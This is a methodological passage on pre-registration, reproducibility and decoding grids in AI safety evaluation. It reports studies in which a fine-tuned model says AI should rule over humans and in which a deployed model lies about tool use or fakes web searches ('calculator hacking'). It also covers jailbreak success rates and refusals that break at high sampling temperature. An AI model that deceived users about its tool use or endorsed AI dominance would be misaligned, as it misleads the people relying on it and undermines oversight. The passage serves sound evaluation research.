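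In February, Gringras concluded from G = 0.000 that no overall index could achieve any reliability. That conclusion was too strong even then, because the interval for G reached 0.752 and so included values that many researchers would call good. Gringras's project page listed the zero among its six headline figures without the interval. In the October analysis, G is still 0.00 on the data before exclusions, but it is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. With only five models left in the calculation, the study cannot determine G with any precision. The advice not to base deployment on a single score still holds, but on the weaker ground that nobody knows how reliable such a score would be.

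The two versions also describe the plan differently. The February paper states that "No specification was modified after data collection began" and presents the logistic regression as the registered model, although its summary of an appendix mentions an adaptation from a mixed model. The October log records the switch explicitly. In the February version, the benchmark's instructions went into the user's message and the critic could ask for up to two revisions. In the October version, the instructions went into the system prompt and the critic could ask for one revision; according to the log, both ran as registered.

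The October version also stops presenting some claims as confirmatory. The February version described a separately registered second phase as a "confirmatory trial". The plan for that phase called for new test items, but all 600 items also appear in the main dataset, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. The October version describes the results as descriptive. It also describes the comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions as exploratory, whereas the post about the early version had called it a registered confirmation.

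Registration therefore kept the margin and the list of predictions from being changed. It didn't prevent mislabelled items, wrongly served models, coding errors or an inaccurate account of what had been registered. An early version also used keyword matching for scoring instead of the registered judge, and returning to the judge changed several exploratory findings. Because the plan was public and fixed, readers could identify these departures. Without registration, they would have had two differing papers and no earlier document to check them against.

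### Eight chosen questions and 48 registered ones

Registration can also reveal how much a headline number depends on the choice of test questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should rule over humans. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, compared with about 6% on 48 pre-registered questions.

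Misalignment rates of 20% and 6% can both be correct for the same model if they come from different sets of questions. Suppose a pool of 48 questions contains eight that draw misaligned answers 20% of the time and forty that do so 3.2% of the time. The average over the pool is (8 × 20 + 40 × 3.2) / 48, or 6%. Anyone who repeats the eight questions will get about 20% again, so the result is reproducible, but it provides little evidence of how often the model would misbehave on questions that nobody had selected.

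Selection can also inflate a rate through luck alone. If a pilot collected ten answers to each of 100 questions, and every question had a true misalignment rate of 6%, about twelve questions would show at least two misaligned answers by chance, and about two of those would show three or more. The eight questions with the highest rates would average a little over 20% in the pilot, but about 6% when asked again. Collecting fresh answers to the same questions removes this inflation, but not the inflation from picking questions that really do provoke more misaligned answers.

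The results on the registered questions support the paper's central claim that training on a narrow task can cause misbehaviour elsewhere, since the authors chose those questions without knowing how the model would answer. The results also suggest that the effect is less than a third as frequent as the better-known figure implies. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because neither set of questions is a sample of what users ask. The eight questions are still useful for studying the misbehaviour, since a higher rate makes differences between models easier to detect, but the 6% is the better guide to how common it is.

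### When the first seed came before the plan

A late registration can still be informative if the researchers say what they already knew. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it 291 harmful requests in each language and flagged unsafe answers with an automatic safety classifier, called a guard. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, but they detected no change in English.

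The team trained the model with seeds 42, 1 and 2, and registered its main hypotheses after a first stage had shown the result for seed 42. The hypotheses were that the Korean rate would rise more than the English one, that the SafeGrad training method would reduce that rise, and that the model would refuse fewer harmful requests in Swahili, a language absent from the training data. The paper calls these claims confirmatory only for seeds 1 and 2.

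| Training seed | Result known at registration? | Korean rise | English rise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Yes | 14.1 points | 0.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 1 | No | 10.3 points | 0.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 2 | No | 13.7 points | 2.1 points | 11.6 points |

The prediction of a Korean rise came from seed 42, so only seeds 1 and 2 could have contradicted it. Both supported it, which makes two successful tests, not three. The first result is probably somewhat exaggerated, because striking results are the ones that prompt predictions. Here the exaggeration seems modest, since the gap averages 10.6 points over the two new seeds and 11.8 over all three.

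New seeds don't test whether the results depend on the choice of prompts, however. All three models answered the same 291 requests, so an oddity in the Korean translations would reappear with every seed. On a second benchmark of 200 other harmful prompts, Korean again rose more than English, by 8.7 points. The study detected no difference between Korean and Chinese there, although Korean had exceeded Chinese by 8.4 points on the original requests. The contrast with English looks fairly robust, but the idea that Korean is especially vulnerable may be specific to one benchmark.

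Nikkumbh and colleagues classify all their other claims as exploratory, including several that they registered before the relevant runs. They do this because they kept a rolling log and chose each new check in light of earlier results, without correcting for the number of checks. This cautious rule groups together claims of quite different strength. The team registered its tests on Granite 4.1, an IBM model, before running that model at all, but never registered its comparison of guard verdicts on harmless prompts. Both count as exploratory, so readers learn more from the date of registration than from the label.

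The dates matter most for the human readings, which tested the guard's accuracy. Readers marked Korean answers as safe or unsafe without knowing which model wrote them.

1. One of the authors read answers to 94 prompts and marked 1 answer from the original model and 5 from the fine-tuned one as unsafe. The difference was not significant (p = 0.22).
2. The team then registered a second reading by the same author, on 145 other prompts. The counts were 5 and 11 (p = 0.070).
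3. It next registered a reading by an outside native speaker, who marked 11 and 28 answers as unsafe on 225 prompts (p < 0.001). The marks came back in a format that the registration had ruled out, and the team accepted them anyway.
4. Two more outside speakers read answers to 150 prompts without any registration. Both found a significant rise (p < 0.001 in each case).

Repeating a test until it gives a significant result raises the risk of a false positive, to about 23% for five independent tests at the 5% level. Repeated testing cannot plausibly explain why three separate readers each reached p < 0.001, so the Korean rise is probably real. It is a bigger problem for Granite, where two readers found no rise and the two later ones did, on only about 50 prompts. The paper calls that result "likely but not established".

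The paper lists 14 deviations from its registered plan, including a hypothesis that the team never tested. The test required clean Korean training data, but 7 of 30 rows failed a spot check that allowed at most 3 failures. A paper without pre-registration would usually leave out an untested hypothesis like this.

### Registered and ordinary studies in other fields

Case studies cannot show whether registration changes results in general. Medicine and psychology have enough registered studies to attempt a comparison.

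*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart and lung trials funded by a US health institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when trials had to declare that outcome in a public registry, 2 (8%) did. Other differences between the two periods could also have contributed to the drop. Standard care had improved, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with the biggest benefits. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the trend.

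In psychology, the largest contrast comes from registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of that gap must come from the journals' promise to publish, which removes the penalty for a null result. Many of the registered reports were also replications, and researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt.

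The evidence for registration without advance acceptance is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in pre-registered studies and 0.36 in others. But van den Akker and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the pre-registered ones. Those studies did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated the required sample size in advance. Differences in topic may account for part of the gap in the 2019 paper, since the 2024 comparison used related studies.

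The content of a registration seems to matter. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments. They found little sign that registration alone reduced selective reporting, but they found less selective reporting when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

No comparable count appears to exist for machine learning or for language-model safety. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched for papers mentioning pre-registration and found four, which indicates how rare the practice was but not whether it changed results. In February 2026, Gringras described pre-registration as almost entirely absent from AI safety evaluation. A useful comparison would need a sizeable set of registered studies, matched with unregistered ones on the question, model and benchmark.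 Until someone assembles one, any estimate of how much registration shrinks published safety effects has to come from fields with different methods and incentives.

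## Registering predictions about models not yet released

If a model has already been released, a registration cannot rule out that the team first tuned its prompts and settings on that model. Rerunning the registered prompts will not reveal the tuning either, because prompts chosen for producing the published number will probably produce it again.

Registering a study before the model is released prevents researchers from choosing their analysis or predictions after seeing the results. In 2026 one group registered an analysis and then ran it on the next model that any of four companies released. OpenAI registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave with real users, and later compared the forecasts with real conversations.

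### Running the plan on the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (June 2026) describes a protocol meant to stop p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, trying as many versions as they like.
2. The researcher registers the final version, with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
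3. The researcher waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

Registering predictions about models not yet released helps protect against tuning a study to produce the predicted result, because the researcher cannot tune anything on an unavailable model and a configuration tuned on one model often stops working on another. The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could dismiss an inconvenient model as ineligible. The rule can name model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify what happens when a new family appears.

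### How often tuned results carried over

The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labelled each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. Public chatbots did not exist yet, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had put these people on a diet, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs.

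The study ran both tasks on 20 models under 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording and examples, the temperature and top-p, and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. Some prompts were deliberately leading, including one that suggested polished or generic wording could be a sign of AI writing.

A configuration counted as a "hack" on a given model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. A hack transferred if the same configuration also crossed the threshold on the next model released, skipping any model that gave no valid output. The main measure was the share of hacks that the protocol would have stopped:

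mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model / hacks that have a next model to run on

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 6 of the 100 reviews as AI when given them in batches of ten at temperature 2.0. The next model, GPT 5.2 Chat, labelled none under the same configuration, so the hack did not transfer. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3 and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 11, so this second hack did transfer.

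| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The researchers also followed their protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. The table includes all seven.

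The food-diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the 53% threshold is low. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of tries, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59 heads. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%. In the published results, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% threshold, while 27% of hacks crossed it again on the next model. A configuration that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model, as one would expect if most of these hacks were noise. For the peer reviews, the figures are 12% and 26%, so some of that tuning carried over to the next model.

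Stopping noise is still useful, since a researcher hunting for a significant result will often find noise. But the mitigation rates do not show how well the protocol stops a leading prompt that really biases models. About one hack in four also still succeeds, far above the 5% error rate that a significance test is supposed to have. A researcher who registered the configuration with the highest rate on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, could succeed somewhat more often, although the protocol still stopped at least 60% of those attempts.

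Waiting for a newer model without registering predictions would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search the configurations would have found one that worked.

### When a model counts as released

The protocol assumes that a model has a clear release date. The researchers ran every model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* gives the release date as 31 March 2026, six days after the registration. But Design for Online's *xAI* lists a beta version of Grok 4.20 with an OpenRouter identifier and a date of 12 March. If both dates are right, people could use some version of the confirmatory model almost two weeks before the researchers registered their plan.

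Nothing suggests that the researchers tried the beta, and their conclusion does not depend on it. All seven hacks would have failed on the next eligible model, Claude Opus 4.7. Still, an eligibility rule should cover betas and previews explicitly.

Researchers cannot control when the next model arrives. Between August 2025 and May 2026, someone registering on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for a release from the four companies, but the longest gap was seven weeks. A narrower list of eligible models means a longer wait. The plan may also fail on the new model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results under any configuration, and three of the four Grok models gave none at temperature 2.0.

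### From labelling tasks to safety effects

Both test tasks used the model to measure something else. Humans wrote the 2020 reviews regardless of which model reads them, so when two models disagree about a review, one of them is wrong. Most safety studies measure the model itself, so two models can refuse different shares of harmful requests without any measurement error.

The protocol fits safety research best when the new model is the judge. The hypothetical team could keep its checkpoints A and B and register that the first eligible model released afterwards will label the checkpoints' replies. If the team had worded the judge's instructions so that B's half-answers would count as compliance, a new judge might not respond to the wording the same way. Applying the 73% figure here would mean assuming that judge instructions transfer about as often as prompts for spotting AI reviews, and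 that the same holds for a difference between two conditions. The researchers tested neither assumption. They used yes-or-no labels on 100 items per task and measured a single rate each time.

Other safety claims are about models in general, such as the claim that a certain scaffold makes models less safe. Testing the next model is a fair way to check whether the effect transfers, but if it doesn't, the reason is hard to identify. The team may have tuned its prompts to the old model, or the new model may really behave differently. Gringras found that one scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. Developers also train new models against known attacks, so reporting a real weakness can cause it to disappear from later models.

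The researchers checked whether their protocol suppresses true effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, and the next model detected the effect about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample. This is reassuring for labelling tasks, where the effect is in the data, but it provides little evidence about effects that are properties of the model. For those, a team could register the next five eligible models instead of one, since tuning is a poor explanation for an effect that appears on four of the five.

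### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

A safety test can give an accurate score and still be a poor guide to how a model will behave with the public. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem. The team took ChatGPT conversations between users and GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use. The share of replies that the graders flagged was the forecast for GPT-5.4. To score the forecasts, the team ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026.

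Some forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

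The team described errors like these with a ratio that treats overestimates and underestimates alike:

multiplicative error = max(forecast / observed, observed / forecast)

For calculator hacking it is about 21. The registered tests used a different measure, the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is a probability p, and the graders flag K of N replies, the score is

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

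Lower scores are better, and common behaviours carry more weight. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but fabrication is common, so in the comparison with a forecast of no change, this error worsened the simulation's score more than its error on calculator hacking did.

Williams and colleagues registered two baselines for comparison. The first assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The second used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. Models fail these prompts far more often than ordinary requests, so the team estimated how test scores relate to real rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both for the three earlier models. The second baseline covers only nine of the 20 categories.

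The team filed two sets of forecasts and then corrected its analysis. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better and the p-value for the average difference.

| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
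| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The April version came from a more realistic simulation. After looking at the outcomes, the team found a programming error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline and a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2. The team reported both corrections, although they made the simulation look worse, and states that the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmatory. The only significant result from a registered forecast therefore relied on a faulty baseline, and the simulation never significantly beat the assumption that nothing would change.

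Williams and colleagues describe the 6 March registration as coming before the release, but the model had probably been public for about a day by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, due to start seven days after deployment, started on 12 March. The delay matters little, because the measurement period had not begun when the team registered and the card already contained some forecasts. In the card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4.

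### Registered and retrospective results

Several of the study's best-known figures combine the GPT-5.4 forecasts with retrospective ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose real rates were already available when the team ran the simulations. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all three models. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a log scale, covers 60 forecasts, 40 of them retrospective.

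The same is true of the claim that simulation predicts the direction of large changes 92% of the time (12 of 13 cases), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for Challenging Prompts. A change counts as large if the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two, but four cases are too few to show that one method is better.

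The simulation was also more accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least that much, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It may well be most useful where a new model behaves differently from the old one, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could help considerably.

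A third registered prediction was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would be 0.5%. The team's audit found no new kind, as predicted. This is evidence for the prediction only if the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the only support for that is one retrospective test, which found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 traffic. The method cannot detect much rarer failures in any case, and OpenAI puts its limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

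### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to Grok 4.20 can rerun the 11 labelling configurations, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the GPT-5.4 forecasts because the conversations are private. Outsiders can read the registration and confirm its date, but they have to trust OpenAI's observed rates and its statement that no team member looked at them before 21 April, almost four weeks after the measurement period ended.

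Public conversations can partly substitute for private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The error was much larger, a factor of about 37, in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. An outside group could therefore register its own forecasts for ordinary chat, but it would still need the company to reveal how accurate they were.

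## Fixing the decoding settings in a grid

The specimen registration for checkpoints A and B fixes a single decoding setting, temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9. This stops the team from trying several settings and reporting only the most striking result, but it leaves open whether B would also comply more often under greedy decoding or at temperature 1.0. To find out, the team can list several settings in advance, run them all and report every result.

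### How far decoding can move a safety rate

Much of the concern about decoding settings comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. According to *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), that study found that changing only the decoding parameters moved the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. In response, Islam and colleagues fixed one setting, temperature, at 0 and sent harmful requests, many of them in Bengali, to 18 models. They reasoned that this separates a model's decision from sampling noise. Their 18 results are comparable with each other, but if decoding matters as much as Huang and colleagues found, results at temperature 0 are weak evidence about a chat product that samples.

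Later studies mostly find that more randomness weakens refusals, though usually by much less. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten replies at temperature 2.0, a very high setting. On average, 91.9% of refusals survived, and 84.0% did for the worst model. Some of the lost refusals were garbled, but for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. A study that counts a prompt as broken after one success in many attempts will therefore report a much larger effect than one that averages the attempts.

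The effect also varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 and found more harmful output at 0.7 from every model based on Llama, but no discernible difference from those based on Mistral. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on how many tokens the model can choose from) on two reasoning models that they had trained to refuse. Attacks succeeded more often as each setting rose. Temperature had the largest effect, especially above 0.8 on a set of jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

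Larsen, however, found the least compliance at the highest temperature tested. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) confirmed that raising the temperature can make attacks succeed more often, but ranked sampling behind safety fine-tuning, model size and quantization as an influence on safety. Since neither the size nor the direction of the effect is predictable, a team can't correct a result from one setting to get the result for another and has to run both.

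### Building the grid

A grid's axes are the settings that will vary. For A and B, the team chooses temperature and top-p because both change the distribution that replies come from. It picks a few levels on each axis and records a reason for each. Greedy decoding makes the results comparable with most research on attacks. Temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 are, in this example, the settings of the chat product that will use the model. Temperature 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and top-p 1.0 switches off truncation.

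Crossing the axes means running every combination. Three temperatures and two values of top-p give six combinations, but only five are distinct because top-p has no effect at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy. Two checkpoints at five settings make ten cells, and 400 requests in each cell produce 4,000 replies. Changing one setting at a time would require fewer replies, but it would miss interactions. For example, top-p might matter little at temperature 0.7 and a lot at 1.0, where unlikely tokens are more probable and so truncation removes more probability.

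Each new axis multiplies the number of replies the team has to generate. Testing three limits on reply length, for example, would raise it from 4,000 to 12,000, which is a good reason to leave out any axis that nobody expects to affect the results.

Before running anything, the team also decides how to combine the cells into a conclusion. It might register the difference at 0.7 and 0.9 as the primary measure, and write "B complies more at every setting tested" only if all five differences are positive. It reports every cell, including any that failed, because a missing cell could contradict the rest. Having all the cells also lets readers apply a different rule if they disagree with the team's.

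### SafetyRepro and its 612 cells

The same approach can cover the whole testing procedure. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) asked how often the choice of procedure decides which of two models scores better. They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest also appeared in Gringras's study. The other two were ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implicit hate speech, and CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social stereotypes. They used about 295 items from each benchmark and varied the procedure along four axes.

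| Axis | Levels |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Minimal; with a role ("a careful and honest assistant"); detailed instructions; step-by-step reasoning |
| Decoding | Greedy; temperature 0.3 with top-p 0.9; temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring | Free-form; log-probability |

In free-form scoring, the model writes a reply and software extracts the answer. In log-probability scoring, software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. This involves no sampling, so log-probability scoring has no decoding axis. Most benchmarks therefore have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 free-form configurations and 4 × 3 = 12 log-probability configurations, or 48 in all. CrowS-Pairs allows only log-probability scoring, so it has 12. The total is 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells.

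Li and colleagues sorted the levels into tiers by how well they could justify each one. The core tier has greedy decoding, temperature 0.3 and the first three templates, which follow earlier benchmarks or popular testing software. The stress tier has temperature 0.7 and the step-by-step template. They acknowledge that neither sampling temperature is a published default, so the grid's templates represent common practice better than its decoding settings do.

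For each pair of models on a benchmark, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which model A scores higher, N₋ the number in which model B does, and |C| the total number, including ties. The rank-flip rate is

rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

If A leads in 30 of 48 configurations, B leads in 16 and 2 are ties, the rate is 16/48, or 0.33. An evaluator who picked a configuration at random would have a one-in-three chance of getting a ranking opposite to the majority's. A rate of 0 means the ranking never reverses, and the maximum is 0.5, an even split. The rate is based on which model leads overall and is separate from the flip rate of individual prompts.

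The highest rate was 0.479, for one pair of models on TruthfulQA, where the model that led less often led in 23 of the 48 configurations. On XSTest, the three models appeared in all six possible orders, so an evaluator could have put any of them first, second or third by choosing the configuration.

### Which choices reversed the rankings

These headline figures combine all four axes. Li and colleagues recalculated them with parts of the grid removed, which helps separate decoding from the rest. The table gives the highest rank-flip rate among the three model pairs.

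| Benchmark | Full grid | Without temperature 0.7 | Without step-by-step template | Free-form only | Log-probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.472 | 0.417 | 0.361 | 0.000 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.417 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.306 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.167 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 | | 0.250 |

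Decoding contributed little to these rates. Removing temperature 0.7 left them almost unchanged except on BBQ, where the rate rose, which is possible because each rate is a share of the remaining cells. In the log-probability column, which involves no sampling, rankings still reversed on four of the five benchmarks, so changes to the template and the number of examples were enough to reverse them. On XSTest, however, one of the six orders appeared only when temperature 0.7 was included.

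The scoring method mattered more, particularly on TruthfulQA. All 12 log-probability configurations ranked the models in the same order there, and the free-form configurations gave a rate of 0.361. The rate reached 0.479 only when an evaluator could choose between the two methods. Switching methods moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by as much as 46.8 points. One method scores what a model writes and the other scores which listed answer it assigns the highest probability, so part of the headline figure comes from comparing two different measurements rather than from unstable rankings within one.

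The rank-flip rate also treats a lead of 0.1 points like a lead of 20. With 295 items and a score near 60%, the standard error is about 3 points, so two equally good models could often swap places through noise alone. Li and colleagues checked this on a small part of the grid by repeating four TruthfulQA configurations on three random subsets, each with 80% of the items. The models kept the same order every time, but this is a fairly weak check because the subsets overlap heavily.

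Some of the results may not hold for larger models. Li and colleagues repeated the test with four core configurations on larger versions of two of the models. The gap between the highest and lowest XSTest score shrank from 34.6 to 6.8 points for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for both. The six orders on XSTest may therefore occur mainly in small models, while the sensitivity of TruthfulQA looks more general. The study did not test how models respond to jailbreaks, and Li and colleagues call their benchmarks "alignment-related" and not tests of safety in the broader sense.

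### What the researchers fixed in advance

Li and colleagues fixed the levels on each axis, the excluded combinations and the definition of the rank-flip rate before seeing results. Afterwards, they chose which model pairs to highlight, which pass marks to use as illustrations, and which four configurations to treat as the most conservative. Those later choices do not affect the main rates, because the main rates cover every cell.

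Li and colleagues call the grid "commit-stamped" rather than "pre-registered" because they recorded the rules in a Git commit, not with an outside registry. The paper withholds the commit's identifier for blind review, so readers cannot check the date. The team had already run all 612 cells with an earlier version of the software, in which a review found eight bugs. The most serious cut the end off long prompts, sometimes removing the question. Correcting the bugs changed the result in one cell by 51 points. Setting a grid in advance doesn't protect against this kind of error, but keeping the old results for every cell let the team measure the effect of the corrections.

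Even a complete list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B with three widely used evaluation packages, each using greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 items and seed 42.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% | |
| HELM | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The scores differ by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. On TruthfulQA, Inspect has the model choose between the letters A to D, while the other two packages score the text of the answers in different ways. The packages also use different prompt wording and may have drawn different items, so the study can't attribute the gap to any one cause. To make a score reproducible, researchers need to name the package and its version, and keep the exact prompts and scoring code.

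### Crossing temperature with quantization

When companies deploy a model, they often both sample at a higher temperature than the evaluators did and quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested whether each change worsens the other's effect on safety. They crossed nine models with three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They report 161 of the 162 possible configurations, with about 322,000 replies in total. Six models jointly judged the replies.

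A design like this can measure an interaction, meaning the extent to which the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = both changes − quantized only − higher temperature only + neither

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on the original model at temperature 0, 14% after quantization, 15% at a higher temperature and 17% with both changes. The separate effects are 4 and 5 points, so adding them to the baseline would give 19%. The interaction is 17 − 14 − 15 + 10 = −2 points, so the two changes together raise the success rate slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. An evaluator who tested each change only separately would not measure the 17% rate.

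Prasad and Pal's own index of compound damage ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combined effect was mostly no larger than the sum of the separate effects. They conclude that the two changes do not systematically compound.

On its own, 4-bit quantization left attack success unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with; its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures often changed average attack success only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable, and up to 53.0% of them changed at temperature 1.0. A grid cell with only one reply per prompt would not show this instability.

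The finding that quantization is usually harmless depends on the method of quantization. Prasad and Pal used one method for 8 bits and another for 4 bits, so their precision axis varies both the number of bits and the method. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) reports a pre-registered study of three small models under greedy decoding. A common 4-bit method reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%, but made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue harmful replies when the researcher had supplied the first few words. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no detectable effect on either model. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M version changed them by more than 3.

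"4-bit" is therefore too vague a label for a level in a grid. The plan should name the method, the software and its version or, better, give the hash of the quantized file. Kaya also ran an 8-bit version of each model, which was expected to make no difference. The 8-bit versions' compliance rates did not differ significantly from the originals', although the labels of individual prompts often changed. Including such a level takes little extra work and shows how much variation to expect from a change that has no overall effect.

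### When a setting is refused or ignored

With open weights, researchers control the decoding software and can run any cell in the grid. With a hosted model, they send the settings to a company's server along with the prompt. Some hosted models accept no temperature setting, which leaves part of the grid empty. Others accept a given temperature but produce no usable output at it, as three of the four Grok models did at temperature 2.0 in the next-model study.

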